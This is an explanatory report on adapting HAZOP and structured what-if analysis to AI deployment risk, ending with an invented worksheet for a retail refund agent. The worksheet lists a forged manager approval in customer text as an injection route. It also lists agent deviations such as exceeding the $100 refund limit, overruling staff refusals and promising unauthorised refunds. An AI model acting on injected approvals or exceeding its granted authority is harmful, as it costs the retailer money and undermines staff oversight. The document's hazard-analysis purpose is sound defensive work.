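# Adapting HAZOP and Structured What-If Analysis to AI Deployment Risk Assessment

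## How a HAZOP works

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a team review of a design. The team takes the design one part at a time and uses a fixed list of short words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than", to identify possible departures from what was intended. For each departure, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. Chemical engineers have used the method for about sixty years. The question is whether HAZOP, or a faster related method called SWIFT, would improve the way organisations assess AI deployments before launch, and whether people without training in hazard analysis can do the work. A deployment here means the model together with its tools, data and permissions, the people who use it or work beside it, and the procedures of the place where it runs.

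### Origin and standard

The method comes from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. In the early 1960s, according to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a page of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, ICI reviewed how different parts of the company checked plant designs. It concluded that the quality of a check depended too heavily on who was on the team. The company asked its method-study specialists for a formal procedure that they could hand over to the engineers. In 1963 three people spent three days a week for four months on the design of a new phenol plant. They began with "critical examination", a technique that asks what alternatives exist to each feature of a design, but came to look instead for deviations, meaning ways in which the plant might depart from what its designers intended.

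HAZOP came into wide use after the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works, which killed 28 people. Oil companies adopted it next, followed by food and water companies, which were more concerned about contamination than explosions.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a standard for the method, IEC 61882. The current edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), replaced the first edition of 2001, and the responsible IEC committee lists no successor in preparation. An AI deployment would be a new subject for HAZOP, but the method already extends to subjects without pipes. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of the first edition, allows the part under study to be a step in a sequence of operations, and counts data and software as "material". Its worked examples include a train protection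 system and an emergency plan. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), a national edition of an international catalogue of risk techniques, also lists organisational changes and the drafting of legal contracts among HAZOP's uses.

### The procedure

The team needs a written description of the system before it can start. A plant requires detailed drawings, while a set of role descriptions or a draft procedure is enough for an organisation or a procedure. The team uses these documents to identify the design intent, a statement of what the system should do. BSI defines it as the designer's "desired, or specified range of behaviour", so a flow that varies within its limits is not a deviation.

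The facilitator, who leads the study, divides the system into nodes. A node is a part of the system small enough to examine on its own, such as a pipe between a pump and a vessel, the vessel itself, or one step in a procedure. The team then restates the design intent for each node. Node size is a matter of judgement. Very small nodes produce pages of repetition, while with large ones the team saves time but may miss things, as Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns. Primatech also recommends a "global" node for the whole process, since a flood or a power cut affects many nodes at once.

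Each node has attributes, which are properties that can deviate from what was intended. In a pipe these are flow, pressure, temperature and composition; in a control system they might be a signal or the order of events. Process engineers call an attribute a "parameter", and the current standard uses the term "property". Teams often pick attributes from a checklist, but Primatech thinks this practice probably makes them miss hazards. It prefers that the team first write down what the node is for and then derive the attributes from that.

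Combining a guideword with an attribute gives a deviation, so NO and "flow" give "no flow". The basic set has seven guidewords, and Rausand's lecture slides *HAZOP* (2005) add several more for timing and sequence. The last column below applies them to a pipe that carries treated cooling water to a chemical reactor.

| Guideword | Meaning | In a cooling-water line |
|---|---|---|
| NO | None of the intention happens | No water flows |
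| MORE | A quantity rises above the intended range | Water flows too fast |
| LESS | A quantity falls below the intended range | Water flows too slowly |
| AS WELL AS | The intention happens, and something else with it | The water carries oil |
| PART OF | Only some of the intention happens | Water flows without its anti-corrosion additive |
| REVERSE | The logical opposite happens | Water runs back toward the supply |
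| OTHER THAN | Something quite different replaces the intention | Steam fills the line |
| EARLY, LATE | The timing differs from the intention | An operator opens the valve ten minutes late |
| BEFORE, AFTER | A step happens out of sequence | The chemical feed starts before the cooling |

Some combinations, such as "no temperature", mean nothing, and the team skips them. Others need interpretation. For example, the team can take "as well as flow" to mean anything else that could happen while the liquid is flowing. Primatech notes that the liquid could polymerise and block the pipe. The list of guidewords can also be extended. Standards Malaysia suggests phrases such as "wrong object" and "wrong action" for human error, and researchers have recently proposed guidewords for AI.

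For each deviation that seems credible, the team identifies possible causes and consequences. It then lists the existing safeguards. A safeguard is anything that prevents the deviation, detects it or limits its consequences, such as an alarm, a relief valve or an operator who would notice. If the team judges the safeguards too weak, it records an action and the name of the person who must carry it out. If it lacks the facts to decide, it records what it needs to find out. The team then moves to the next guideword and, after the last one, to the next attribute or node.

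The scribe enters all this in a worksheet, with a row for each deviation or for each of its causes. BSI makes finding detailed solutions a secondary aim of the meeting and leaves any that come up for the designers to consider.

Sources differ on how much the guidewords guarantee. IEC describes them as a systematic way to stimulate participants' imagination, while ASEMS Online credits them with "complete coverage of all possible problems". Researchers have tested this claim of completeness by counting what teams find.

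### A cooling-water line

Suppose the reactor in the table runs a reaction that gives off heat. A jacket surrounds the vessel, and the line's design intent is to supply the jacket with enough treated water to hold the contents at 80 °C. At start-up the jacket carries steam instead, because the reaction needs warmth to begin. Three rows of the worksheet might read as follows.

| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Existing safeguards | Action and owner |
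|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Pump stops; someone shuts a valve in error; blockage; burst pipe | Reactor overheats, the reaction accelerates, the vessel may rupture | High-temperature alarm; operator can stop the chemical feed by hand | Fit a trip that stops the feed when water flow drops (instrument engineer) |
| Reverse flow | Pump stops while pressure in the jacket exceeds pressure in the supply | Jacket empties; if its wall leaks, chemicals enter a water supply that other units share | Non-return valve at the pump | Add the valve to the inspection schedule (maintenance lead) |
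| Other than water | Steam valve sticks open after start-up | Jacket heats the reactor when it should cool it | Written start-up procedure | Fit an interlock so that the steam and water valves cannot both open (process engineer) |

Anyone who knows the plant would worry about losing the cooling water, so the first row needs no special method. The guidewords start to help in the third row, because someone imagining a cooling failure thinks of too little water and may never consider steam. The third row also tests the remedy from the first, since a low-flow trip might not react if steam is still moving through the pipe.

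The same accident also comes up in another row. At the reactor node, the team will later ask about "more temperature", and Rausand lists cooling-water failure among the usual causes of that deviation. The team therefore considers the accident twice, once starting from the cooling failure and once from the high temperature. Standards Malaysia lists this repetition as a drawback of the method because it makes concentration hard to sustain, but it also gives the team a second chance to catch what it missed the first time.

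It also doesn't matter much which guideword leads the team to a hazard. Rausand lists a burst pipe under "no flow", while the Ministry of Defence's example lists a burst hose under "more flow". Both are defensible, depending on which side of the break the analyst has in mind.

Keeping causes, deviations and consequences in separate columns matters, but beginners find it difficult. Primatech gives the example of a maintenance step, "replace check valve". A check valve lets fluid pass in only one direction. A novice asked to apply REVERSE to this step may write "improper maintenance", which is a cause. The deviation is that someone has installed the valve backwards. A novice applying OTHER THAN to "replace gasket" may write "leak", which is a consequence of fitting the wrong gasket. Such mistakes can end the discussion early, because a team that has written a consequence in the deviation column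 may never ask what else the wrong gasket could do.

### The team and its hours

The facilitator asks the questions and makes sure that the team follows the method and covers every node. Rausand wants this person to have no responsibility for the process under review, and under the standards, the facilitator should have training and experience in leading such studies. A scribe fills in the worksheet, preferably on a projector so that everyone can see what is being recorded. A designer explains how the system should work and how a given deviation could arise. An operator, who runs the system or will run it, describes what happens in practice. Other specialists join as needed, most often from maintenance, control systems and safety.

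Standards Malaysia also calls for people who are not directly involved in the system, since designers can find it hard to look for faults in their own work. The 2001 standard gave a team size of four to seven. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) points out that IEC dropped that figure in 2016, perhaps to avoid setting a norm that would not suit every study. Primatech's own range is three to eight.

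ICI wanted a procedure that depended less on the people in the room, and HAZOP only partly met that aim. The first disadvantage ASEMS Online lists is that a HAZOP's success depends on the leader's facilitation and the team's knowledge.

A HAZOP is slow. Primatech allows about two hours for a simple node, two to four for a medium one, and four to six or more for a complex one. At those rates, ten medium nodes take 20 to 40 hours of meetings, or 120 to 240 person-hours for a team of six, excluding document preparation and follow-up on actions. A medium-sized chemical plant, with around 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, needs about 40 meetings. Teams can't just hold longer meetings, because participants lose concentration. Rausand limits a session to two hours, although Primatech reports sessions of three to six hours with breaks.

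The HAZOP team needs a nearly complete design to examine, but it must meet while changes are still affordable. Engineers usually compromise by holding the study at the end of detailed design, as a last check before construction begins.

### SWIFT

The Structured What-If Technique, or SWIFT, was developed in the same industry to reduce the effort a HAZOP requires. ASEMS Online's *SWIFT*, a companion page in the Ministry of Defence's guidance, describes a workshop in which four to eight people examine whole systems or subsystems, such as a ship's propulsion, rather than going pipe by pipe as a HAZOP team would.

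The leader also prompts the team with broad categories of trouble instead of guidewords, including external influences, operating errors, equipment malfunction, utility failures and emergency operations. In each category, the team first thinks up its own questions, beginning "what if" or "how could", and then consults a prepared checklist for anything it has overlooked. The checklist comes second because a team that starts with it tends to stop thinking. The team then discusses consequences, existing safeguards and recommendations, much as in a HAZOP.

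The leader of a SWIFT may join in the discussion and, in a short study, may also take the notes. Leaders need training, but Standards Malaysia says they can usually acquire it quickly. This makes SWIFT attractive to organisations with no hazard analysts on staff.

The Ministry of Defence's two pages apply HAZOP and SWIFT to the same operation, the transfer of fuel from a tanker to a ship at sea. The HAZOP worksheet covers the flow of fuel. It lists a closed inlet valve, which would starve the pump and damage it, and fuel that could siphon back and spill when a sailor disconnects the hose. The SWIFT worksheet covers the wider operation, including heavy seas that might drive the ships together, an operator who connects the hose to the wrong tank, a cast-iron pump that cracks in the cold, and an emergency that forces one ship to manoeuvre with the hose still attached. Only the burst hose appears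 in both. These are short teaching examples, so they don't measure how much the methods overlap in practice, but they do show where each method directs a team's attention.

SWIFT's looser structure also makes it harder to check. A reviewer can see from a HAZOP worksheet that nobody applied LATE at the fourth node. A list of what-if questions doesn't show what was left out, and ASEMS Online warns that this makes oversights difficult to detect. A team can combine the two methods by running SWIFT over the whole system and keeping HAZOP for the parts where the design is unusual or the consequences would be severe.

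### Neighbouring methods, and the rating of risk

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists each component or step of a system, the ways it can fail, and the effects of each failure. Hospitals use a version called HFMEA. Red teaming, the established practice in AI, means testing a system by trying to make it behave harmfully. FMEA starts from a part that fails, whereas HAZOP starts from an intention that is not met. Both work from a description of the system, but red teaming requires a system, or at least a model, that the testers can run.

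Finding a hazard and rating its risk are separate tasks. The first edition of the standard, in BSI's text, defined a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The cooling-water worksheet lists a possible rupture without estimating how often the pump stops. Many teams then rate each entry. They may place it on a risk matrix, which plots likelihood against severity, or multiply scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, as in FMEA.

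In the second edition, IEC blurred the distinction between hazard and risk by replacing "hazard" with "risk" in much of the text. It now calls HAZOP a tool for identifying risks, in line with a broader definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Primatech judged that the new wording might confuse practitioners but would not change what they do.

The older distinction is more useful for AI deployments. An engineer can look up how often pumps of a given type fail, but a team about to launch a new AI product seldom has any comparable record. Its ratings may therefore be little better than guesses, even where its list of hazards is good. Most of the research on how well HAZOP performs measures how many of a system's hazards a team listed.

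## The case for guideword analysis of AI deployments

Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, complain that teams look for ethical hazards in AI ad hoc, if at all, and that the results depend on the abilities of the people present. ICI made much the same complaint about its design checks, and supporters of guideword analysis think ICI's remedy would work for AI too. They expect it to make a team look at every part of a deployment, including the staff, permissions and procedures around the model. They also expect the team to be able to start before the system is complete and to leave a record that an outsider can check.

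### What the method offers

Suppose a clinic buys a language model that drafts replies to patients' messages, and a receptionist approves each draft before it goes out. Testers can run the model to see whether it gives dangerous medical advice. A HAZOP team would also look for deviations that don't require the model to malfunction. At the node where the receptionist approves drafts, NO means a draft goes out unapproved, and MORE means so many drafts arrive that the receptionist stops reading them. At the node where the model looks up a patient's record, AS WELL AS means the model can also access other patients' records.

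An experienced assessor might think of all this unprompted. With guidewords, the team relies less on that experience because it must consider each combination or dismiss it as meaningless. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the same principle to automated hazard analysis. Its software opens a slot for every combination required by STPA, a related method that examines the commands in a system, and a language model must fill each slot or justify leaving it empty.

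*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how people work with a hospital robot as well as the robot itself. The team is developing the two-armed robot to hold patients with weak upper bodies in position for a breast X-ray, which radiographers can't do themselves because of the radiation. Clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives first wrote down the workflow together. The team then applied SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, in combination with STPA. Many of the hazards came from actions at the wrong moment and from people misreading the robot's state, rather than from broken parts. These findings can't all be credited to the guidewords, because the team used SHARD for technical and procedural deviations and STPA for unsafe interaction with the user.

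The robot was still a prototype, so the team could turn the hazards into design requirements. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that the findings of such an early analysis lose their value if the finished system departs from the design the analysts examined.

Researchers have also applied HAZOP to AI that advises clinicians. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) describes two such studies. Molloy and McDermid adapted HAZOP and derived safety requirements from the results. Jia and colleagues combined SHARD with a statistical technique that learns which variables in a dataset depend on which others. Hagiwara and colleagues think these approaches still concentrate on faults in the AI and pay too little attention to how clinicians trust its output or misread it. They rate HAZOP and SHARD as "moderate" at representing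 human–AI interaction, and STPA as "explicit".

That rating is the researchers' own judgement, given as a reason for choosing STPA. They did not run the methods side by side. A HAZOP team could make "the clinician's reliance on the diagnosis" an attribute and apply MORE to it, but they would have to think of that attribute first, because the guidewords don't supply it.

The claim about the record is easier to support. A guideword worksheet is easier to audit than what most brainstorming sessions leave behind. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) reports on a robotic walking frame that helps frail patients stand up. One row of the worksheet applies NO to the condition that the battery holds enough charge. In the resulting scenario, the robot begins to lift the patient, stops halfway, and the patient falls. A number links the row to an entry in the hazard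 list (a fall caused by the robot) and to a recommendation (calculate the worst-case power consumption beforehand). If engineers later change the battery, they can find the rows they need to reopen.

### Keeping the words and changing the attributes

The standard guidewords come from chemical plants, and people who adapt HAZOP to AI disagree about whether to keep them. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) argues for replacing them, since HAZOP seems unsuitable for vehicles without modification because the standard has no guidewords for an automated vehicle's specific tasks. Guiochet instead keeps the guidewords and looks for new attributes.

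He finds them in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. One kind of diagram shows a task and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. Another shows the messages that pass between the person and the robot, and a third shows the robot's operating modes. The team applies guidewords to each condition, message or change of mode. A message's attributes include its order, timing, recipient and contents. NO means the message is not sent, while OTHER THAN, applied to the recipient, means it goes to the wrong recipient. This approach should transfer well to language-model deployments, which consist largely of messages between users, models and tools.

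The approach produces many combinations. The standing-up task alone has nine conditions, so six guidewords give 54 possible deviations. Guiochet's laboratory applied the method to three robots. One analyst did most of the work on each, and robotics experts checked the results. Each study took less than half a month of one person's time. The figures below cover the task and message diagrams.

| Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst found meaningful | Hazards in the final list |
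|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot, first project | 1,694 | 768 (45%) | 21 |
| Walking frame | 993 | 297 (30%) | 16 |
| Factory robot, second project | 2,520 | 152 (6%) | 28 |

Guiochet describes the three projects as nearly equal in complexity, yet the share of meaningful deviations ranges from 6% to 45%. Some of that spread probably reflects the analysts rather than the robots. Even with a fixed list of guidewords, the result evidently depends on who applies it. The hazard lists vary much less than the percentages, perhaps because the analysts reached the same hazards through many different rows.

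SHARD uses only five guidewords: omission, commission, early, late and value. Stefanakos and colleagues kept all five and rewrote the definitions for a robot. "Omission" originally meant that a communication never arrives, and their definition also covers a robot that fails to notice a request for help. "Commission" covers a robot that moves when nobody has asked it to.

Menon and Rainer keep most of the standard guidewords, but the ethical version of X-HAZOP, their proposed family of methods, defines a deviation against what the user expects instead of what the designer intended. EARLY, for example, means that a function occurs before the user expects it. This could help where designers can't specify every intended function, a difficulty that *ARGOS* (2026) raises about robots that take open-ended instructions.

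Five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis tried the ethical version on Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen. The nodes were the robot's functions and characteristics, including its degree of autonomy. Using the guideword MORE, they identified loss of privacy, addiction to the robot and erosion of the user's confidence. Using OPPOSITE, partly in combination with autonomy, they identified deception and loss of trust. They ran out of time before covering every combination.

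All five said the discussion after the guidewords was the most useful part. Menon and Rainer therefore value that discussion above rote use of the words, and suggest that the facilitator step back and take notes later in the session. Their other trial, which did not involve AI, also supports this view. Eleven people used guidewords to critique one another's fiction, and between 82% and 90% agreed that the method helped creatively. These are opinions from very small groups. They are also in tension with the argument from coverage, because if most of the benefit comes from free discussion, a team gains less by completing every row, and a lighter method such as SWIFT might do nearly as well.

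### Inventing words for AI

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) is the best-known official contribution to the other strategy. Colin Chambers works in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE funded the work, but the presentation carries a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect HSE policy.

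Chambers argues that HAZOP and similar methods were designed for predictable systems and therefore miss hazards from training data, deliberate attacks and "concept drift", in which conditions change until what a model learned no longer holds. Chambers proposes guidewords including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". The test case is a small driverless vehicle that carries parts around a factory, and AI makes all its steering and speed decisions. The nodes are the vehicle's systems for navigation, object detection, path planning, control and decision-making.

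The published part of the worksheet has five rows. Standard guidewords can reach all five deviations, provided that the team chooses a suitable attribute.

| New guideword | Attribute in Chambers's worksheet | Deviation | A standard guideword that also reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Sensor input | The vehicle takes a shiny floor for open space | OTHER THAN, applied to how the vehicle classifies the floor |
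| Bias amplification | Training data quality | The vehicle detects some objects, such as dark ones, less reliably | PART OF, applied to the set of objects detected |
| Overconfidence | Model confidence | The vehicle is too sure of its clearance and attempts a risky manoeuvre | MORE, applied to the model's confidence |
| Drift | Algorithm state | Performance declines over time and movements become erratic | LESS, applied to accuracy over several months |
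| Generalisation failure | Feature importance | The vehicle fails to respond properly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | NO, applied to the correct response |

The entries in the last column depend mostly on the attribute, and an engineer who knows little about AI might never propose "the model's confidence" as something to examine. The new words provide that knowledge, which suits Chambers's aim of a method for traditional engineers who work alongside AI specialists. "Drift" adds the most, because the standard words direct attention to a departure at a particular moment, whereas a model's accuracy can decline so slowly that no single day looks abnormal.

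The drawback is that the new words apply to fewer parts of a system. A team can apply LATE to a water valve, an alarm or a manager's approval, but "generalisation failure" makes little sense outside a model. In Chambers's excerpt each new word appears once, with one attribute, so the list is more like a checklist of known AI failures. A team that used only such words would also tend to neglect people and procedures, and covering those was a large part of the reason for choosing HAZOP.

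They also make it easy to put a cause or a consequence in the deviation column, a mistake Primatech sees in beginners. One of Chambers's rows has "drift" as the guideword and "concept drift" as a cause, so a team could fill it in without learning anything.

HILLS, an earlier method, mixes the two strategies. Qi, Conmy and colleagues presented it in 2022 in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They divided a system into three levels and ran a HAZOP on each. Their test case, an underwater vehicle that uses cameras and an image-recognition model to find its dock, had eleven nodes. Three belong to the whole system, such as the user and data transmission. Six belong to the model's development and use, including data collection, labelling and deployment. The other two are functions inside the model.

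The researchers redefined MORE and LESS to refer to amounts of data, and PART OF to mean an incomplete definition or setting. They added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (some data can't be labelled) and "perturbed" (an attacker has altered the data). "Wrong" is hard to tell apart from OTHER THAN, and "incomplete" from PART OF. "Perturbed" is more useful because the standard words don't prompt a team to think about attackers.

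HILLS benefits more from its choice of nodes than from its guidewords. At the system level, the team can find that the vehicle misclassifies an object, but not why. When labelling is a node, the team can consider the deviation "wrong label", identify low accuracy as a consequence, and propose a remedy such as checking the labels. However, an organisation that buys its model can't examine most of these nodes.

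Qi and colleagues also use guidewords to connect the levels. When NO appears in both "no action" by the vehicle and "no localisation", the team considers whether one causes the other. They admit that this works only if the experts choose identical words, and that the choice is quite subjective. Experts are more likely to choose the same words from a short, fixed vocabulary than from a growing list of special terms. The sensible compromise is to use the standard words throughout a deployment and add a few, such as "drift" and "perturbed", at the nodes where a model processes data.

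### Language models and a rejection

None of these test cases is a deployed language model. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex, its code-writing model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, included findings from the analysis, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explains the method. Instead of guidewords, the analysis used broad sources of hazard such as applications, system design, law, security and economic effects, so it was closer to SWIFT than to HAZOP. It went well beyond the model's output and included the hazard that programmers would trust Codex so much that they overlooked errors they would otherwise have caught.

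A HAZOP team can study permissions, approval steps and staffing on paper before the system is finished. But it can't judge from a diagram how often a model will ignore an instruction, so it needs test results, or experience with the same model elsewhere, to decide which deviations are credible. Khlaaf and colleagues tested what Codex could do before they analysed its hazards, because they reasoned that a traditional risk assessment assumes some knowledge of a system's abilities and ways of failing, and that nobody yet had this knowledge for language models.

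Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, considered both HAZOP and SWIFT but recommended neither. They reviewed risk techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for use by companies that aim to build AI as capable as people. They classed HAZOP as a traditional technique for hardware reliability that may be too simple for catastrophes involving complex interactions. They preferred the fishbone method, in which a team diagrams the causes of an undesired event by repeatedly asking why. In their view, it overlaps with HAZOP and SWIFT but allows more freedom because it has no fixed list of words.

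Their subject was catastrophe on the scale of millions of deaths, so the verdict doesn't settle what a bank or hospital should do before it launches an assistant. The comparison with the fishbone method is also weak, because a fishbone diagram starts from a known event, whereas a HAZOP team starts from the design and looks for events nobody has identified yet. The lack of freedom is deliberate, since a team with no fixed list can skip whatever it finds dull. The label "hardware reliability" fits FMEA better than a method that also covers procedures and organisational changes.

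The objection about interactions is stronger, because a HAZOP team examines one node at a time. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also raise it in *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*. They write that a conventional HAZOP leaves it unclear how a fault in one module affects the modules downstream, so a team may overstate a danger that a later module would catch or understate one that it would miss. They had their analysts record the operating conditions and downstream effect for each deviation, then used the results in an STPA.

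The problem of interaction is acute for agents, meaning language models that act through tools. *POIROT* (2026) has a group of agents analyse hazards in their own previous session. The procedure uses a description of the agents' roles, workflow and components to list regions where errors can arise, much like the list of nodes in a HAZOP. But the agents then look for the root cause of a failure that has already happened, while a HAZOP is meant to be done before launch.

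### Comparisons with other evidence

Most of these studies show that a team can apply the method to a system with AI or a robot in it and identify plausible hazards. That is a low bar, since brainstorming would do the same. Guiochet went further and compared the guideword analysis of the walking frame with a preliminary hazard analysis, a looser method for the early stages of a project. A safety analyst and robotics experts had done the preliminary analysis in a workshop and found six hazards. The guideword analysis found the same six and ten more, including the risk that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency.

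This is good evidence that the guideword study added something, but not that the guidewords were responsible. Guiochet credits much of the improvement to the diagrams, which set out every scenario of use, and the workshop might have found more if it had used the same diagrams. The comparison covers one robot and one laboratory, and it does not count the hazards that both methods missed.

Menon and Rainer compared their results with the list of ethical hazards in BS 8611, a British standard for robots. The list does not include two of the hazards from the Ari workshop, erosion of confidence and a change in what an activity means to the user because of how the robot responds to it. Participants believed they would have missed a number of the hazards without the guidewords, but no second group tried to find the hazards by other means.

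None of the published accounts of the factory vehicle, the underwater vehicle, the walking frame and Ari compares its findings with later accidents or near misses. The closest thing to a check against a system's behaviour comes from the WATonoBus, a driverless shuttle bus at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Sun and colleagues applied seven guidewords, including "loss of function", "intermittent" and "locked function", to five modules of its software and reported 35 malfunctions. Seven times five is also 35, so the total may reflect the number of combinations more than the number of separate dangers.

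They then used the combined HAZOP and STPA to design simulated tests. For perception, they expressed "less than intended" as a measurable error in the bus's estimate of an object's position. When following a lane past a crosswalk, the bus stopped meeting its safety requirement once that error reached about 0.47 metres. In computer vision, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) also describes a catalogue of critical situations, drawn up with an adapted HAZOP, that testers can use to judge whether their test data are thorough.

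At a T-junction, 1,130 of the 3,072 simulated arrangements of vehicles and pedestrians led to at least one error. In some of them the bus became stuck in the middle of the junction, a hazard that the analysis had not identified.

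## A worked study of an AI refund agent

The following example shows how a guideword study of a language-model deployment might run. An online retailer plans to launch an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and the returns policy, replies, issues refunds, and passes hard cases to staff. The retailer, its rules and every hazard in the tables are invented, but the product is realistic. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing division has added new abilities, including refunds, to the AI agents it offers customer service departments.

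### Five nodes and their design intent

The team follows a message through the deployment and divides the route into five nodes. At each node it examines three attributes: content (what passes through the node), timing (when and in what order things happen), and authority (who or what may decide).

| Node | Content | Timing | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | The customer's full text and photographs | Reaches the agent within a minute | Customers may make requests about their own orders but can't change the agent's rules |
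| Retrieved records and policy | The customer's order and the returns policy now in force | The agent fetches both afresh for each request | Only the published policy page counts as policy |
| Reply | The correct decision, with the reason | Within two minutes | The agent promises only what it may grant |
| Refund command | One refund, for the right item and amount | After the agent has checked the order, and within five minutes of the decision | Up to $100 per order; staff approve anything larger |
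| Handover to staff | The conversation, the photographs and a short summary | An employee responds within 15 minutes | The employee decides, and the agent stops acting on the case |

The agent must hand over any claim above $100, any report of an injury, and any customer who asks for a person or seems distressed.

The team needs exact figures, because nobody could say when LATE applied if the handover rule were "promptly". Vague rules also affect testing. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes audits of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which small ambiguities in the policy rules could change whether an agent's work counted as a success. The retailer can take its 15-minute limit from California law. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, businesses in the state must try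 to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back.

### The count and the hours

The team uses the seven basic guidewords and LATE. IEC allows extra words as long as the team chooses them before the examination begins. The workload is then:

5 nodes × 3 attributes × 8 guidewords = 120 deviations

120 deviations × 5 minutes = 600 minutes, or 10 hours

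The five minutes are an assumption, but Primatech's allowance of two hours for a simple node gives the same total, and timings from a real study suggest that the figure is about right, though only as an average. In *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops*, Turner (2018) timed every worksheet line in a two-day, five-node HAZOP of an unmanned North Sea platform. The team of fourteen completed 201 lines in 11 hours 35 minutes, or about three and a half minutes a line. At that rate, 120 lines would take seven hours, but one deviation can need several lines. "No flow" at the first node filled six and took 52 minutes.

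The retailer should also book more than ten hours. Breaks, lunch and introductions to each node took up over a quarter of Turner's two days. The first node alone took 4 hours 17 minutes, against an average of 1 hour 50 minutes for the other four, so a slow first morning doesn't mean the schedule has failed. An inexperienced leader could add even more time. Bridges and Massello (2024), in *Optimizing PHA-HAZOP while maximizing brainstorming*, draw on more than 8,000 hazard studies by their consultancy. They say a new leader takes three times as long to cover the same issues, which would turn ten hours into thirty.

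### Discarding combinations

IEC describes the combinations as a matrix in which some cells stay empty. For the refund command, the 24 cells might look like this.

| Guideword | Content | Timing | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No refund goes out, although the reply promised one | Dropped: no meaning | Dropped: same as MORE |
| MORE | The refund is too large | Dropped: same as LATE | The agent refunds more than $100 without approval |
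| LESS | The refund is too small | Dropped: a faster refund does no harm | The payment system blocks refunds that the agent may make |
| AS WELL AS | The agent also cancels the rest of the order | Two open conversations each trigger a refund for the same item | The agent's login also lets it change bank details |
| PART OF | Dropped: same as LESS | Dropped: no meaning | Dropped: same as MORE |
| REVERSE | The agent charges the customer | The refund goes out before the order check | The agent overrules a refusal by staff |
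| OTHER THAN | The agent refunds the wrong customer | Dropped: same as LATE | The agent relies on a forged approval |
| LATE | Dropped: belongs under timing | The money leaves days after the decision | Staff approve a large refund after the agent has paid it |

Fifteen of the 24 deviations remain. If the same proportion remained at the other nodes, the team would discuss 75 of 120 deviations. Guiochet's analysts kept between 6% and 45% in their robot studies, so a real team might well be stricter.

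Most of the dropped cells duplicate another one, and dropping them loses nothing if the team has recorded the idea elsewhere. Dropping a cell because it sounds odd is riskier. "As well as timing", for example, can describe a customer with two conversations open at once, even though the phrase seems like nonsense at first.

This matters because the leader usually makes the selection alone. IEC expects the leader to choose the applicable combinations in advance to make good use of the experts' time, and Bridges and Massello estimate that filling in a standard set of deviations beforehand saves 10% of a project's total time. The leader of a chemical plant study can use decades of worksheets to decide which cells are empty. A retailer launching its first agent has no such record, so its leader should send the team the dropped cells, with reasons, and let them restore any.

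### The worksheet

The eight rows below come from all five nodes. Each ends with a test to run, a safeguard to add or a question to answer, and the job title of its owner. A real worksheet would give the owner's name.

| Node and deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Next step and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming message, OTHER THAN authority: the text includes a forged approval from a manager | The agent can't reliably tell a customer's text from an instruction by staff | The agent makes a refund that the policy forbids | $100 limit in the payment system | Test: send forged approvals in varied wordings (security lead) |
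| Records and policy, OTHER THAN content: the agent retrieves last year's policy | The old page is still in the search index | The agent wrongly refuses or grants refunds to many customers | None | Safeguard: delete expired policies from the index and log the version behind each decision (web manager) |
| Records and policy, LATE timing: the delivery record is a day old | The courier sends its updates overnight | The agent refunds a "lost" parcel that arrived that morning | None | Question: how old can a delivery record be? (logistics manager) |
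| Reply, MORE authority: the agent promises a refund it may not grant | The model writes the reply freely, with no link to the refund limit | The retailer must honour the promise or argue with the customer | A second model screens replies | Safeguard: software inserts refund amounts, and only from approved refunds (software lead) |
| Refund command, AS WELL AS content: the agent refunds a broken lamp and cancels the rest of the order | One permission covers both actions, and the customer wrote "I don't want it any more" | The customer never receives goods they still want | Confirmation email | Test: check every change to the order as well as the refund (test lead) |
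| Refund command, AS WELL AS timing: two conversations each trigger a refund | The agent in one conversation has no access to the other | The retailer pays twice | Monthly check of the accounts | Safeguard: the payment system rejects a second refund for the same item (payments manager) |
| Handover, NO content: a distressed customer never reaches a person | The agent hands over only on request, and this customer describes a burn from a heater without asking for anyone | The customer gets no help, and the heater stays on sale | A telephone number on another page | Test: run conversations with distressed customers who never ask for a person (head of customer service) |
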